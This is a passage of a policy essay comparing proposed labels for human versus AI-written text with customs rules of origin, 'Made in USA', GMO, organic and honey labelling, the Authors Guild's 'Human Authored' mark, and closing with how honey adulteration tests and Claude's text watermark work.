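| Rule | 3,000 words: author drafted, model rewrote | 2,000 words: model drafted, author rewrote | Human words in the whole report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last substantial transformation | AI | Human | 6,000 |
| First draft | Human | AI | 7,000 |

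The totals look similar, but the rules classify half the report (5,000 words) differently, and neither describes those words well. Under a last-transformation rule, the author gets no credit for the 3,000 words they worked out and wrote before the model restyled them. Under a first-draft rule, the model's 2,000 words would still count as AI writing even if the author replaced every sentence. Amazon applies this kind of rule to self-published books, treating AI-drafted text as AI-generated even after substantial human editing.

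Both rules are also easy to exploit. Suppose a person can rephrase 1,000 words of a model's draft in an hour, without needing to understand the subject. At $50 an hour, rephrasing a 10,000-word draft costs $500. Under a last-transformation rule, the seller could then call the report human and collect the $3,000 that clients in the earlier example would pay for human work, instead of $500.

Authors could also exploit a first-draft rule by typing a few careless pages, having a model turn them into a polished report, and truthfully claiming to have written the first draft. The rule would need to specify how complete a draft has to be, and how much new material a model can add before it counts as having drafted the text itself.

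Customs law does not grant a new origin for processing intended to avoid tariffs. A labelling body could likewise disregard rewriting done only to change the label, but it would struggle to prove the motive, because almost any edit can pass as an attempt to improve the prose. Fixing the share of sentences that a person must change would be easier to enforce, but then the easiest way to comply would be to change that many sentences and stop.

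### Minimal operations for writing

The most useful part of customs law to borrow is probably its list of minimal operations. For text, the list could include correcting spelling and punctuation, formatting, making dates consistent, checking that citations follow a house style, and converting files between formats. It should apply to both people and models, so that correcting the spelling in a draft would not change whether the text counts as human or AI writing. The AI Act's exception for standard editing is similar, but it only keeps human text from being marked as AI-generated.

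Some operations are hard to classify. Sorting goods is minimal, but an editor who chooses 20 letters from an archive of 5,000 may have done most of the creative work on the book. Cutting up cloth is also minimal, but cutting a rambling draft to a third of its length can determine what it argues. A sensible list might count choosing between two versions of a paragraph as minimal, but not choosing the contents of a whole book, and someone would still have to decide the cases in between.

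Translation is the hardest operation to classify. The Commission treats AI translation as standard editing that needs no mark. The U.S. Copyright Office regards a translation as a new work based on an existing one, so a human translator can claim copyright in the new wording but must exclude the original from the claim. Translation could reasonably go on the list of minimal operations if the label describes where the ideas came from, but not if it describes where the wording came from, because the translator has chosen all the words. A labelling body would therefore have to decide what the label describes before writing the list.

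Fact-checking that leaves a draft unchanged would not count under any version of this test, because it transforms nothing. Yet an expert may spend days verifying a model's draft and find no errors. That work could matter more to a reader than any amount of rephrasing, so review needs a separate statement on the label.

Even with a good list, someone would have to judge the case of the rewritten 5,000 words. Courts and customs authorities have been deciding what counts as a new product for more than a century, and importers can request a ruling before they ship. Yet *Gibson-Thomsen* and *Uniroyal* are still hard to reconcile. Ladhani finds that the Copyright Office's decisions on AI works appear to follow uniform reasoning but lack a transparent method, and proposes that examiners consider the nature, extent and perceptibility of the human contribution, in that order. The Office gave opposite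 answers on *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, even though it had specialist examiners and the artist's own account of the process.

Most authors would have to apply the word "substantial" to their own drafts, with no examiner and a financial stake in the answer. Two honest authors who had done the same amount of rewriting could easily choose different labels, and a dishonest one could choose the more profitable label and defend it as a matter of opinion. A labelling body could reduce this problem by publishing examples of edited passages, with a ruling on each, and adding more as disputes arose. It would need many examples before novelists and consultants understood "substantial" in much the same way.

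## Percentage thresholds and what they measure

Trade negotiators often set a percentage to avoid arguing over the word "substantial". Under a value-content rule, a product originates in a country or region if a set share of its value or cost comes from there. Two customs officers with the same invoices should then reach the same answer. But someone first has to decide what to count, and the example report is anywhere from 40% to 99.7% human depending on that decision.

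### The North American formulas

The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) replaced the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) in 2020. Goods that originate in the region pay lower duties or none. For many goods, origin depends partly on regional value content, and traders can usually choose between two formulas in Global Affairs Canada's *Uniform regulations regarding the interpretation, application, and administration of Chapter 4*:

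- Transaction value method: RVC = (TV − VNM) ÷ TV × 100
- Net cost method: RVC = (NC − VNM) ÷ NC × 100

RVC is the regional value content, as a percentage. TV, the transaction value, is the producer's selling price for the product, excluding international shipping costs. VNM is the value of non-originating materials, meaning materials that do not qualify as North American. NC, the net cost, is the producer's total cost minus marketing, after-sales service, royalties, shipping, packing and unusually high interest.

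In one of the regulations' examples, a producer spends $100 on each unit: $40 on foreign materials, $30 on regional materials, $20 on other production costs and $10 on overheads. Marketing, royalties and other excluded costs account for $12 of the total, so the net cost is $88. The regional value content is (88 − 40) ÷ 88, or 54.5%. The threshold for this product is 50%, so it qualifies.

Suppose the producer sells each unit for $110. The transaction value method then gives (110 − 40) ÷ 110, or 63.6%. Raising the price to $130 increases the figure to 69.2% without any change in production, because the method counts profit as regional content. This is presumably why many of the agreement's product rules require 60% under this method but only 50% under net cost.

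Both formulas subtract the value of foreign materials and count the rest, including wages and rent, as regional, rather than adding up what the region contributed. Applied to a text, they would subtract the bill for using the model and count everything else as human.

### Cars and the roll-up dispute

Cars have to meet a stricter threshold. It is 75% for light vehicles and their core parts, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *USMCA Auto Rules of Origin Have Increased Costs, Report Finds*, and was 62.5% under NAFTA, according to Mondaq's *Let Them Roll*. Johnson (2023), in *How the US Lost the Fight Over Automotive Rules of Origin*, lists the core parts as the engine, transmission, body and chassis, axle, suspension, steering and electric vehicle battery. Each one must qualify before the car can, so a carmaker can't make up for a foreign engine with local seats and glass.

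The most disputed part of the calculation is roll-up, under which a part that qualifies counts as wholly regional once it goes into a larger product. Global Affairs Canada gives the example of a bicycle that needs 50% regional value content to qualify. The producer makes the frame for $10.60, including $7.50 of foreign materials, and uses another $5.50 of foreign materials in the rest of the bicycle. If all $13 of foreign materials counts, the bicycle reaches only 42.9% and fails. But the frame qualifies as North American, so if the producer designates it as an "intermediate material", its $7.50 drops out of the calculation and the bicycle's regional value content rises to 76.1%.

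There is a reasonable case for this. A company that buys a qualifying frame from a regional supplier can count the whole price as regional, and the designation treats a company that makes its own frames similarly. Roll-up also spares manufacturers from tracing every component back to its raw materials.

The United States objected to roll-up for the core parts of cars. It treated the parts' origin as a separate requirement, so a carmaker whose engine qualified would still have to count the engine's foreign content when calculating the percentage for the whole car. Mexico and Canada disagreed, and a dispute panel ruled in their favour in a report circulated on 11 January 2023. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Trade Retaliation Possible After U.S. Loses USMCA Case on Auto Rules*, the panel pointed out that American negotiators had shared the Mexican and Canadian interpretation during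 the talks. The United States could not appeal, and said it would discuss a possible resolution with the other two countries.

Suppose a car has a net cost of $20,000, half of it in core parts. The core parts are 75% regional, so they contain $2,500 of foreign material, and the rest of the car contains $4,000. If all the foreign material counts, the car is 67.5% regional and fails. With roll-up, only the $4,000 counts, so the car is treated as 80% regional and passes. Its maker could add another $1,000 of foreign material outside the core parts and still pass, though the car would actually be only 62.5% regional.

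The three governments had to review the agreement on 1 July 2026, and the United States did not agree to renew it "in its current form" (Office of the US Trade Representative, *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the USMCA Joint Review*, 2026). The agreement remains in force, but it now faces annual reviews and will expire in 2036 unless the three countries extend it (CBS News, *U.S. says it won't extend key trade deal with Canada and Mexico*, 2026). Mendoza described the same position on 2 November (*North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review*, 2026).

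The car threshold may still rise. *Quiere Trump que los autos producidos fuera de país tengan un 50%* (Flores Rodríguez, 2026) reported in July that the United States wanted 82% regional content, and 50% from the United States alone. Vanguardia's *Estados Unidos aplaza ajuste de reglas de origen del sector automotriz* (2026) reported that the US Trade Representative had proposed postponing changes to the car rules until after November's congressional elections. A higher threshold would not remove the effect of roll-up. If 82% applied to both the example car and its core parts, the car's true regional share could still be as low as 73%.

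### Weight, cost and tiers

Other origin rules base their percentages on different quantities. Under Swiss trademark law, a food can generally be called Swiss if at least 80% of its raw materials by weight come from Switzerland, while at least 60% of an industrial product's manufacturing costs must be incurred there. The essential processing of both must also take place in Switzerland. The calculation for food excludes ingredients that Switzerland cannot grow, such as cocoa, so chocolate made with imported cocoa can still qualify. Research counts towards the cost of industrial products, so a company that designs its products in Switzerland and buys parts abroad can have a high Swiss percentage.

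The US Department of Agriculture uses tiers for organic food. A product can be labeled "100 percent organic", "organic" (at least 95%) or "made with" named organic ingredients (at least 70%). Below 70%, the producer can mention organic ingredients only in the ingredients list. Producers calculate these shares by weight or volume and leave out water and salt, since otherwise the amount of water in a soup would affect its label.

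Some food labels in Australia and the EU give origin as a percentage. Most packaged food made in Australia for sale there carries a bar chart showing the proportion of Australian ingredients by weight, with wording such as "Made in Australia from at least 70% Australian ingredients". In the EU, honey labels have had to list the countries of origin since June 2026, in descending order of share and with each country's percentage. When a blend comes from more than four countries, member states may let packers give percentages for only the four largest shares, provided these make up more than half of the honey.

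The EU's earlier rule allowed the phrase "blend of EU and non-EU honeys", which was equally true of a jar with 1% European honey and a jar with 99%.

### Five percentages for one report

The example report has at least five defensible human shares. The last column applies the organic tiers to each of them.

| What counts as human | Amount | Human share | Highest tier reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words no model touched | 4,000 of 10,000 | 40% | None |
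| Words a person wrote or rewrote last | 6,000 of 10,000 | 60% | None |
| Words a person first drafted | 7,000 of 10,000 | 70% | "Made with" (70%) |
| Words a person worked on at any stage | 9,000 of 10,000 | 90% | "Made with" (70%) |
| Cost | $2,000 of $2,006 | 99.7% | "Organic" (95%) |

All five figures are true, so an author who could choose among them could move the report from no label to the second-highest tier without changing its text.

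A model proposed the outline, but this does not affect any of the word counts. Customs law has a similar gap. Global Affairs Canada defines indirect materials as things that help make a product without becoming part of it, such as fuel, moulds and testing equipment, and counts them as regional wherever they come from. A labelling body that copied this rule would probably treat a model's outline or research notes as human, as long as none of their wording appeared in the report.

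Word counts also treat every word as equally important. Suppose the 1,000 words that a model wrote and nobody changed are the report's recommendations. They make up 10% of the length but may be the only part that a busy client reads. A labeling scheme could follow the rule on core parts and require the most important sections to qualify separately. A report could then count as human only if a person had written its summary and recommendations, however high the human share of the total word count.

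### Why cheap AI makes cost shares uninformative

Cost is a sensible basis for a percentage threshold for cars. The USMCA's car rules are meant to increase investment and employment in the industry, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg note, and spending in the region is a fair measure of both. But readers of a report want to know who wrote it, and spending measures little of that when using the AI costs almost nothing.

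Suppose a model writes all 10,000 words of a report for $10. Someone who spends 36 minutes on prompts and formatting, at $50 an hour, adds $30 of labour, which makes the report 75% human by cost and meets the threshold for a car. If the model's price falls to $1, less than four minutes of human work is enough. The transaction value method gives an even stranger result, because selling the report for $3,000 would make it 99.7% human even with the model's price at $10.

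Customs officers sometimes have to correct a misleadingly low price. If a manufacturer gives a supplier free moulds, for instance, the value of the supplier's part must include the cost of the moulds. A labelling body could likewise value the model's work at what a person would have charged for it, instead of the price paid to use the model. If the model's work on the example report would have taken a person 15 hours, it would be worth $750, and the human share would fall from 99.7% to 72.7%.

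This is more plausible, but it depends on an estimate nobody can check. An author who estimated 10 hours would get a human share of 80%. For text, word count is probably a better base than money, despite its faults.

### How roll-up could hide AI passages

Suppose a label counts a report as human if a person drafted at least 75% of its words, and counts any chapter that reaches 75% as wholly human. The example report fails when judged as a whole, because a person drafted only 70% of its words.

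The same report could be divided into five chapters of 2,000 words, with 500 model-drafted words in each of the first four and 1,000 in the last. Each of the first four chapters is exactly 75% human, so all 8,000 of their words count as human. Even if the last chapter counts as entirely AI, the report passes with 80%. It still contains 3,000 model-drafted words, but the calculation counts 2,000 of them as human.

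Further levels make this worse. If three quarters of a report's words are in chapters that just pass a 75% threshold, and a model drafted the rest, the true human share is 56%. If a publisher then counts that report as wholly human within a collection, the collection can pass with a human share of 42%.

The USMCA limits this kind of stacking. When a part and a larger part containing it must both meet a percentage, one producer cannot designate both as intermediate materials. But the limit does not cover parts the producer buys from others, so an equivalent rule for text would not stop an editor from stacking percentages with chapters commissioned from freelancers.

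The same regulations allow a better method. Global Affairs Canada describes a company that buys bearing rings for $1.50 each and turns them into bearings. The rings do not qualify as regional, so the full $1.50 counts as foreign and the bearings' regional content is 47.4%. If the supplier signs a statement that each ring contains only $0.75 of foreign material, the company can use that figure instead, which raises the regional content to 72.7%.

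Contributors to a book could likewise give the editor word counts for human and AI text to add up, instead of labeling each chapter "human" or "AI". An editor with twelve chapters has no practical reason to simplify, unlike a carmaker with thousands of components.

### Ways to game a threshold

Under a 75% first-draft rule, the example report falls five percentage points short. Because clients would pay far more for human work, the author has a strong incentive to close the gap. The author could do this by redrafting 500 of the model's words from scratch, deleting 667 of them, or adding 2,000 words of human writing. After that, more human work would bring no extra reward from the label.

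Padding is the worst of these options for readers, who would get a longer report with the same AI text. It might also be the easiest, since the author could add old notes as an appendix. The net cost method guards against similar padding by excluding marketing costs and royalties, much as the organic rules exclude water. A rule for text could exclude quotations, reference lists, appendices and anything the author had already published.

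Choosing the base is an even easier way to pass, as the five percentages show. The USMCA lets traders choose a formula but restricts second attempts. A trader who used the transaction value method can switch to net cost if an audit shows that a price needs correcting, but one who chose net cost and failed cannot switch to transaction value. Authors would need a stricter rule, because the choice of base can change their result by up to 60 percentage points. The labelling body should choose one base for everybody.

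Authors could also combine or divide works to get a better label. Under the net cost method, a producer may average the figures for similar goods from one plant over up to a year. This does little harm when the goods are nearly identical. But a columnist who wrote nine columns and had a model write the tenth could label all ten "90% human", which would badly mislead anyone who read only the last. Dividing a work can also mislead, for instance if an author published the 4,000 untouched words of a mostly mixed report as a free "100% human" sample. The percentage should therefore describe the whole work offered to the reader.

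### Cutoffs, stated shares and bands

A cutoff is attractive because a buyer has to learn only one word. But if the cutoff is 75%, a report with 75% human drafting gets the same label as one with 100%, while a report with 74% gets no label.

A strict cutoff may also achieve less than its designers hoped. In its *Report to Congress on the Operation of the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026), USTR concedes that the expected effect on the American car industry "has not been fully realized", though it considers the origin rules successful to a certain degree. A US International Trade Commission report found that the same rules had increased costs. These findings don't show what a lower threshold would have done, but they are reasons to doubt that a strict threshold alone would change how authors work.

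A label that states the percentage doesn't change abruptly at a threshold. Redrafting 100 of the model's words would raise the example report's first-draft figure by one point, and it would do the same for a report at 40%, so authors would have no special reason to stop at 75%. The EU's honey rule made a similar change, replacing a phrase that covered almost any blend with a list of percentages. The rule has applied for less than six months, so it is too early to know whether shoppers use the figures, and it cannot stop a packer from lying about what is in the jar.

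Honey has an advantage over text, however. Each kilogram in a blend came from one country, so the shares add up to 100%. Half of the words in the example report passed through both human and machine hands. The simplest solution is to give those words their own category:

- 40% written by a person alone
- 50% worked on by both
- 10% written by a model alone

This avoids having to decide whether the first draft or the last edit matters more, and it is harder to game. An author who lightly rephrased the model's 1,000 words could move them into the shared category at most, and could increase the first figure only by writing something new. The label would still need a list of minimal operations that don't count, because otherwise one AI spellcheck would move the whole report into the shared category. "Worked on by both" also remains vague, since it covers both a restyled paragraph and a completely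 rewritten one.

Most authors would also struggle to work out these percentages precisely. Someone who has moved text in and out of a chat window for weeks is unlikely to know whether the first figure should be 40% or 43%. Broad bands, such as "a quarter to a half", need less precision, but each boundary is a new cutoff, and the example report's shared 50% would fall exactly on one.

The Australian phrase "at least" is probably more useful. An author who had clear records for only 3,500 of the 4,000 untouched words could state that a person alone wrote at least 35% of the report. The USMCA similarly lets producers treat any material as foreign if they would rather not prove its origin. Uncertainty about who wrote a passage then lowers the claimed percentage, and the author can decide whether a higher figure is worth the extra record-keeping.

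## Purity claims and permitted traces

"Made in USA", "GMO-free" and "human authored" are purity claims. They mean that a product came entirely from one source or contains none of something. Buyers understand them more easily than percentages, but few products are completely pure, so anyone who defines such a claim has to decide which traces to permit. Regulators consider the size of a trace, what it does in the product, how early in production it entered, and whether anyone added it on purpose.

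### "All or virtually all"

American companies don't have to say how much of most products is American. But if they advertise a product as "Made in USA" without qualification, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, requires that "all or virtually all" of it be American. According to guidance from FTC staff, this means that final assembly and all significant processing take place in the United States, and that any foreign content is negligible.

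The guidance sets no percentage. The FTC considers how much of the manufacturing cost is American, how far back in production any foreign content entered, and how much that content matters to the product's form or function. If a Nevada company makes watches mostly from American parts but uses inexpensive Swiss movements, an unqualified claim is probably deceptive, because the watches can't tell time without the movements, even though they account for little of the cost. The claim also fails for a ring made of foreign gold, because the gold is valuable and only one step back from the finished ring. It probably passes for a clock radio with a plastic case made from imported petroleum, because the petroleum is much further back and a minor part of the product.

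Enforcement has increased recently. President Trump ordered the FTC in March 2026 to prioritise these claims, and the agency announced three settlements a month later (*FTC Sends Warning Letters Regarding Made in USA Advertising Compliance*). In one, TouchTunes agreed to pay $625,000 (Mon, *FTC Announces "Made in the USA" Sweep*, 2026). It had assembled electronic dartboards in the United States from many foreign components, including some essential to how the boards worked. In another, the shoe company Oak Street had advertised its footwear as "handcrafted 100%" in the United States, but the FTC alleged that some of the uppers came from a Dominican factory and that the company bought outsoles from Brazil. That settlement provides $75,000 for consumers (Arnold & Porter, *FTC Launches Made in the USA Enforcement Sweep*, 2026). In July the FTC sent warning letters to seven companies (Keller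 and Heckman, *FTC Maintains Focus on "Made in USA" Claims*, 2026).

The model's outline for the example report would be hard to dismiss under the FTC's factors. It cost very little and none of its wording appears in the report, but it shaped all 10,000 words and is only one step back from the finished text, so it is more like the gold than the petroleum. The petroleum would be a fairer comparison if the model had only suggested five possible topics and the author had picked one.

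A product that doesn't meet the standard for an unqualified "Made in USA" claim can carry a qualified one, such as "Couch assembled in USA from Italian Leather and Mexican Frame", but the claim must not exaggerate the American contribution. FTC staff describe a treadmill assembled in the United States from imported major parts, with American handlebar covers and other small pieces worth about 3% of the total cost of parts. "Made in USA of U.S. and Imported Parts" would be deceptive, but "Made in U.S. from Imported Parts" would not. Vague verbs can also mislead. A company can say it designed a product in the United States and made it in Finland, but it can't say "Created in USA" about something it invented in Seattle and manufactured in Bangladesh.

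By analogy, "written by a person and an AI model" would be a fair qualified claim for the example report, because the person alone wrote 4,000 of its words. The same phrase would be deceptive if the person had written only 3% of the words.

### What "Product of USA" used to mean

Meat had a much looser standard until this year. The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), the part of the US Department of Agriculture that regulates meat labels, allowed "Product of USA" on any meat processed in the United States, even imported meat that an American plant had only repackaged. When it proposed to change this policy, FSIS (2023) acknowledged that the animals could have been born, raised and slaughtered in another country.

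Companies that used the label this way followed the rules but probably misled most of their customers. In a survey for the agency, most consumers thought "Product of USA" meant the animal was born, raised, slaughtered and processed in the United States. FSIS (2024) then made that the official definition, which has applied since 1 January 2026 (The Daily Intake, *USDA US Origin Labeling Rule Now in Effect*, 2026). A company that only cuts and wraps imported pork can still make a qualified claim, such as "Sliced and Packaged in Oklahoma".

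The new rule requires everything in a food with several ingredients to be American except spices and flavourings. USDA's *Product of USA* advertises the label as a guarantee of "no imported ingredients", although a sausage with imported pepper can carry it. Few shoppers are likely to mind the pepper, but USDA could easily have described the label accurately.

If publishers could label a text "human authored" because a person had checked and formatted it, the label could cover a report written by a model, much as imported beef was once labelled American. FSIS corrected the beef label by asking buyers what they thought the words meant and adopting a definition to match. That approach is worth copying, and a labelling body could ask readers whether they expect "human authored" to cover the plot and the research, or only the sentences.

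### Traces that nobody intended

Food law is stricter about why a trace is present. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1829/2003* (2003) requires labels to disclose when food contains or is made from genetically modified organisms (GMOs). It exempts modified material that makes up no more than 0.9% of an ingredient, but only if its presence is accidental or technically unavoidable. Companies must be able to show that they took appropriate steps to keep it out.

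The American threshold is 5% of each ingredient. Both thresholds determine when a company must disclose modified ingredients, and neither defines "GMO-free". The American one covers unintended traces, such as those from pollen drifting in from a neighbour's modified crop or residue left in machinery. The Agricultural Marketing Service, the part of USDA that wrote the rule, rejected a proposal to allow a similar 5% for deliberate use, as the Ninth Circuit notes in *Natural Grocers v. Rollins* (2025).

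Jewish dietary law has a similar rule. If a forbidden food accidentally falls into a permitted one, the mixture is generally still kosher as long as there is at least sixty times as much of the permitted food. But nobody may add the forbidden food on purpose to take advantage of this rule.

In the example report, the EU threshold would permit 90 words of AI text, the kosher ratio about 160 and the American threshold 500. Because the GMO thresholds apply to each ingredient separately, a labelling body could also apply them to each chapter. A 2,000-word chapter could then contain up to 18 words of AI text under the EU threshold or 100 under the American one, and an author could not put the whole report's allowance into the conclusion. The model wrote 1,000 words, which exceeds all these limits. Even 50 words would not qualify, because the author used the model deliberately.

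AI text sometimes gets into human work by accident. A copy editor might run a paragraph through a chatbot without telling the author, or the author might quote a web page without realising that a model wrote it. Exempting such accidents makes sense because avoiding every one would take a lot of work, and the author gains little from them. But if authors could deliberately use a model for 5% of a 10,000-word "human" report, many would use all 500 words on whichever passage was hardest to write.

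### Ingredients that no test can find

Refining can remove the evidence that an ingredient came from a genetically modified crop. Sugar from a modified beet, for example, may contain no detectable modified DNA. The European Union still requires a label, partly because surveys showed that a large majority of consumers wanted one, and partly to avoid misleading them about production methods.

EU law distinguishes between food produced "from" a GMO and food produced "with" one. Sugar from genetically modified beet needs a label because it is extracted from the beet. Milk from a cow that ate modified maize does not, because the law does not treat the milk as containing material from the maize. Food made with a modified processing aid is exempt for the same reason.

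The American rule exempts refined ingredients if the manufacturer can show that the modified material is undetectable. Once a manufacturer has proved that its refining process achieves this, it doesn't have to test later batches. Grocers and campaign organisations sued, and in October 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that AMS had misread the law. The statute covers food that "contains" modified material, and a substance can be present even if a test fails to find it. The court also noted that the rule's wording would let a manufacturer keep relying on an approved process after someone had invented a more sensitive test.

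The ruling may not change many labels, because manufacturers might end up with much the same exemption on a different legal basis. The court also held that AMS can set a minimum amount of modified material, which could be the smallest amount a particular test detects. *USDA Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rulemaking Timeline Takes Shape* (Begley, Schultz and Howard, 2026) reports that the government called its error "minor" and argued that AMS could adopt the same rule again. According to *Court Sets January 1, 2028 Deadline to Address Key USDA Bioengineered Rule* (2026), a lower court has since ordered the exemption to end on 1 January 2028, and companies can use it until then.

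A labelling body would repeat AMS's mistake if it treated a text as human whenever detection software found no AI writing in it. Paraphrasing would then work like refining, because a company could find a way to reword a model's output that reliably escaped detection and use it on every report it sold. Those reports would be labelled human even though a model had written them.

### What "Human Authored" allows

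The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, applies a purity standard to books. It owns "Human Authored", a certification mark, which is a trademark that others may use only if they meet the owner's published standard. Its *Human Authored Usage Guidelines* restrict the mark to works whose text was written entirely by people, except for a "de minimis" (trivial) amount.

According to the Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ*, a tool may correct errors but may not add text or appreciably change it. Authors can use ordinary spelling and grammar tools that suggest or make changes to individual words, but they can't have a model rewrite whole sentences. The example report would fail because a model wrote 1,000 of its words, and the 3,000 words that a model rewrote would probably disqualify it on their own. The result for the 2,000 words that the author rewrote would depend on how much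 of the model's wording remained.

The Guild's permitted trace differs from the one in food law. The Guild allows a trivial amount of AI text even if the author used the model on purpose, and it mentions no separate exemption for larger amounts included by accident. It also sets no numerical limit, following the US Copyright Office's approach to trivial amounts. Two AI sentences in a novel would presumably be allowed, but it is unclear whether two pages would be.

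The Guild treats the parts around the text inconsistently. An author can use AI for the title, the table of contents and the index, because the mark covers only the body of the book. The cover is also outside the certified text, but the Guild does not allow the mark on AI-generated cover art because that would go against the "spirit" of the programme. The cover rule may be sensible, since a reader who saw the mark on an AI picture might doubt what it meant, but it doesn't follow from the Guild's definition.

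The Guild also relies on the "spirit" of the mark to limit the use of AI for ideas. Authors can use AI for outlining and brainstorming "only at a very high level", and only as preparation. Using it to develop characters or plot is outside that spirit, even if no AI-generated wording appears in the book. Yet the FAQ states that the definition applies only to the text. An author who took a whole plot from a model could argue that the book met the formal condition, and the Guild could reply that its guidance ruled this out. The Guild would do better to put the restriction in the definition.

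The shorter public summary has been less restrictive. One version of the Authors Guild's *Human Authored Certification* page listed "brainstorming or research" among the minimal uses, without any limit. An apparently later version omits brainstorming but keeps research. An author who read only the first version could reasonably have thought that an AI-generated plot was acceptable.

The Guild certifies only books published in the United States and refers authors of British books to the Society of Authors. A title published in both countries could therefore come under two organisations.

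### Hard cases

Suppose a novelist asks a model for a complete plot, including characters and twists, and then writes all 90,000 words alone. No AI wording remains, but the plot is still in the book, much as sugar from a modified beet is still in a cake. The plot is also essential to the novel, as the movement is to the Nevada watch. Both comparisons suggest that an unqualified "human authored" claim would mislead readers. The claim "every sentence written by a person" would be true, but the FTC's guidance on exaggerated claims suggests that the label should also say that a model supplied the plot.

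AI research notes are usually more like cattle feed. A novelist who asks a model how railway timetables worked in the 1920s may use the answer in one scene, and the Guild would allow it. FTC staff contrast the silicon in a computer chip, an early and minor input, with the wood in a table, which is a direct and significant one. The timetable is like the silicon, but if a popular history retells a model's notes in new sentences, those notes are like the wood, and the author's claim to have written the book unaided would be misleading.

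A translated book needs separate claims for the original and the translation. The Guild requires a separate certification for a translated book, and the mark must show whether it refers to the original, the translation or both. An author who wrote a novel in Spanish and had a model translate it into English could certify the Spanish text but presumably not the English one. "Written in Spanish by the author, translated by AI" would be an accurate qualified claim.

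When a historian reads a Hungarian letter through a translation tool and describes its contents, the tool has only helped with the research, but if the historian quotes the translation at length, the quoted wording is AI text. The simplest solution is to credit the tool beside the quotation, as authors already credit human translators, and leave the quotation out of the calculation of AI content.

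Dictation should not count as AI authorship when the software only transcribes speech, because the author has chosen the words and the software adds only spelling and punctuation. This should be acceptable under the Guild's distinction between correcting and changing text. But some dictation tools also remove repetition and polish spoken sentences. If such a tool tidies a rambling account, the result is a mixed work, and the author might not realise it because the tool presents the text as a transcript.

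Assistive technology is a harder case because a strict rule can exclude people who have few alternatives. An author who can't type easily may use software that predicts the next word, and could accept thousands of its suggestions over a book. Much of the text would be AI-generated if measured by where the words came from, even though the author had approved every word. The Guild's tolerance of word-level suggestions would probably protect this author, but it would not protect a dyslexic author who asked a model to rebuild confused sentences.

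The rule should depend on what the tool did, with no exemption for disabled authors. An exemption would be kind, but it would make the label less accurate and might require authors to reveal a disability to use it. Any author could use word prediction without qualifying the claim of human authorship, but would have to qualify it if AI rewrote sentences. In that case, a dyslexic author could state "drafted by the author, sentences revised with AI". Whether this is fair depends on how readers respond to such a label, since even an accurate one could reduce the author's sales.

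### Contributions that leave no wording

The EU's distinction between "from" and "with" is probably the best basis for labeling AI contributions that leave no trace in the wording. A plot, character or argument that remains in the finished work would count, but background research and discarded suggestions would not, because they only helped the author produce it. The model's outline would count, because the report still follows it.

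The main objection to a rule about ideas is that nobody can check compliance by reading the book. A rule limited to wording at least concerns something readers can see, even if its source is uncertain. But an author who takes an entire argument from a model has hidden something many readers would want to know. If a labelling body decides it can't enforce a rule about ideas, it should use a narrower phrase, such as "human-written sentences", because "human authored" would suggest that the label covers more than it does.

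Intent should matter less than it does in food law. The author's motive doesn't change who wrote a passage, and authors could easily claim they included AI text by mistake. The EU avoids judging motives by asking companies what precautions they took. An author could similarly turn off the rewriting features in a word processor and get a written promise from the copy editor not to use a model. These precautions could excuse a stray AI paragraph, but a book should still lose the label if the author learns that the editor used a model to rewrite a third of it.

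The FTC treats suppliers' mistakes similarly. A company can rely on information a supplier gives in good faith, but it must change its marketing once it no longer has a reasonable basis for the claim. An author who relied on the editor's promise would therefore have to remove "human authored" from future copies, but would not have committed fraud by printing it on the first ones.

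## What tests of the finished product can show

In 2021 and 2022, fifteen EU countries, Switzerland and Norway took random samples from 320 consignments of imported honey and sent them to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Ždiniaková, Lörchner and colleagues tested the samples there and found 147 of them (46%) suspicious because they showed signs of added sugar syrup. The laboratory did this without inspecting hives or invoices. If software could test a text in the same way, nobody would have to rely on authors' accounts of how they worked.

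### How adulterated honey passes a test

One of the standard honey tests measures the ratio of two forms of carbon. Maize and sugar cane absorb carbon by a different chemical route from most of the plants that bees visit, so their sugar contains slightly more of the heavier form, and adding maize syrup to honey shifts the ratio. Sugar from rice, wheat and beet has much the same ratio as nectar, so adulterators had a reason to switch to it once laboratories could detect maize and cane. *One in two batches of honey imported into the EU is suspected* (2023), by the consumer organisation foodwatch, names rice, wheat and beet as the sources of the syrups in the EU survey.

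The Joint Research Centre therefore used several methods. Besides measuring carbon, it looked for sugars that are common in factory syrups but rare in honey, and recorded each sample's overall chemical profile with nuclear magnetic resonance. An earlier EU survey, in 2015 and 2016, had used carbon tests and found about 14% of samples suspicious, according to the European Commission. The later survey's share was about three times as high, but the two aren't directly comparable because the earlier survey included European honey as well as imports, and its narrower tests may have missed some of the syrup.

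People also disagree about which tests to trust. foodwatch complained that German state laboratories used outdated methods and so missed most fake honey (yumda's *EU report* (2023)). But newer methods can wrongly flag genuine honey, because they compare a sample's chemical profile with a collection of genuine honeys, and honey from an unusual plant may not resemble any of them. foodwatch said that 46% of the batches "were not really honey", but the laboratory had only called them suspicious.

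Even a perfect test for syrup would not show how the syrup got into the jar. Beekeepers feed syrup to their colonies when nectar is scarce, and some of it can end up in the honey. The European Commission (2023) addressed feeding separately when it explained the survey. An inspector who suspects fraud needs to know whether the syrup came from feeding or was added at a factory, though a shopper who wants to avoid added sugar may not care.

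Text is harder to test for AI authorship than honey is for added syrup, because a word is the same whether a person or a model chose it. A test therefore has to look for patterns across many words. An AI company can deliberately add such a pattern as a watermark. Without a watermark, detection software has to rely on models' stylistic habits.

### How Claude's text watermark works

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the company's method for watermarking Claude's text. The method is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024.

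A language model writes one word (strictly, one token) at a time. At each step it calculates how likely every possible next word is, then picks one of the likely ones at random. After "The weather today was cold and", for instance, it might pick "overcast" or "grey". Normally a random number settles the choice. With the watermark, the software instead uses a value computed from a secret key and the last few words (four, according to Raschka, a writer on machine learning). This value changes whenever those words change, so the model doesn't use "grey" more often overall.

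Only someone with the key can repeat the calculation for each word of a text and count how often the text contains the word that the key favours. Claude's writing matches the key more often than human writing, which matches it only by chance.

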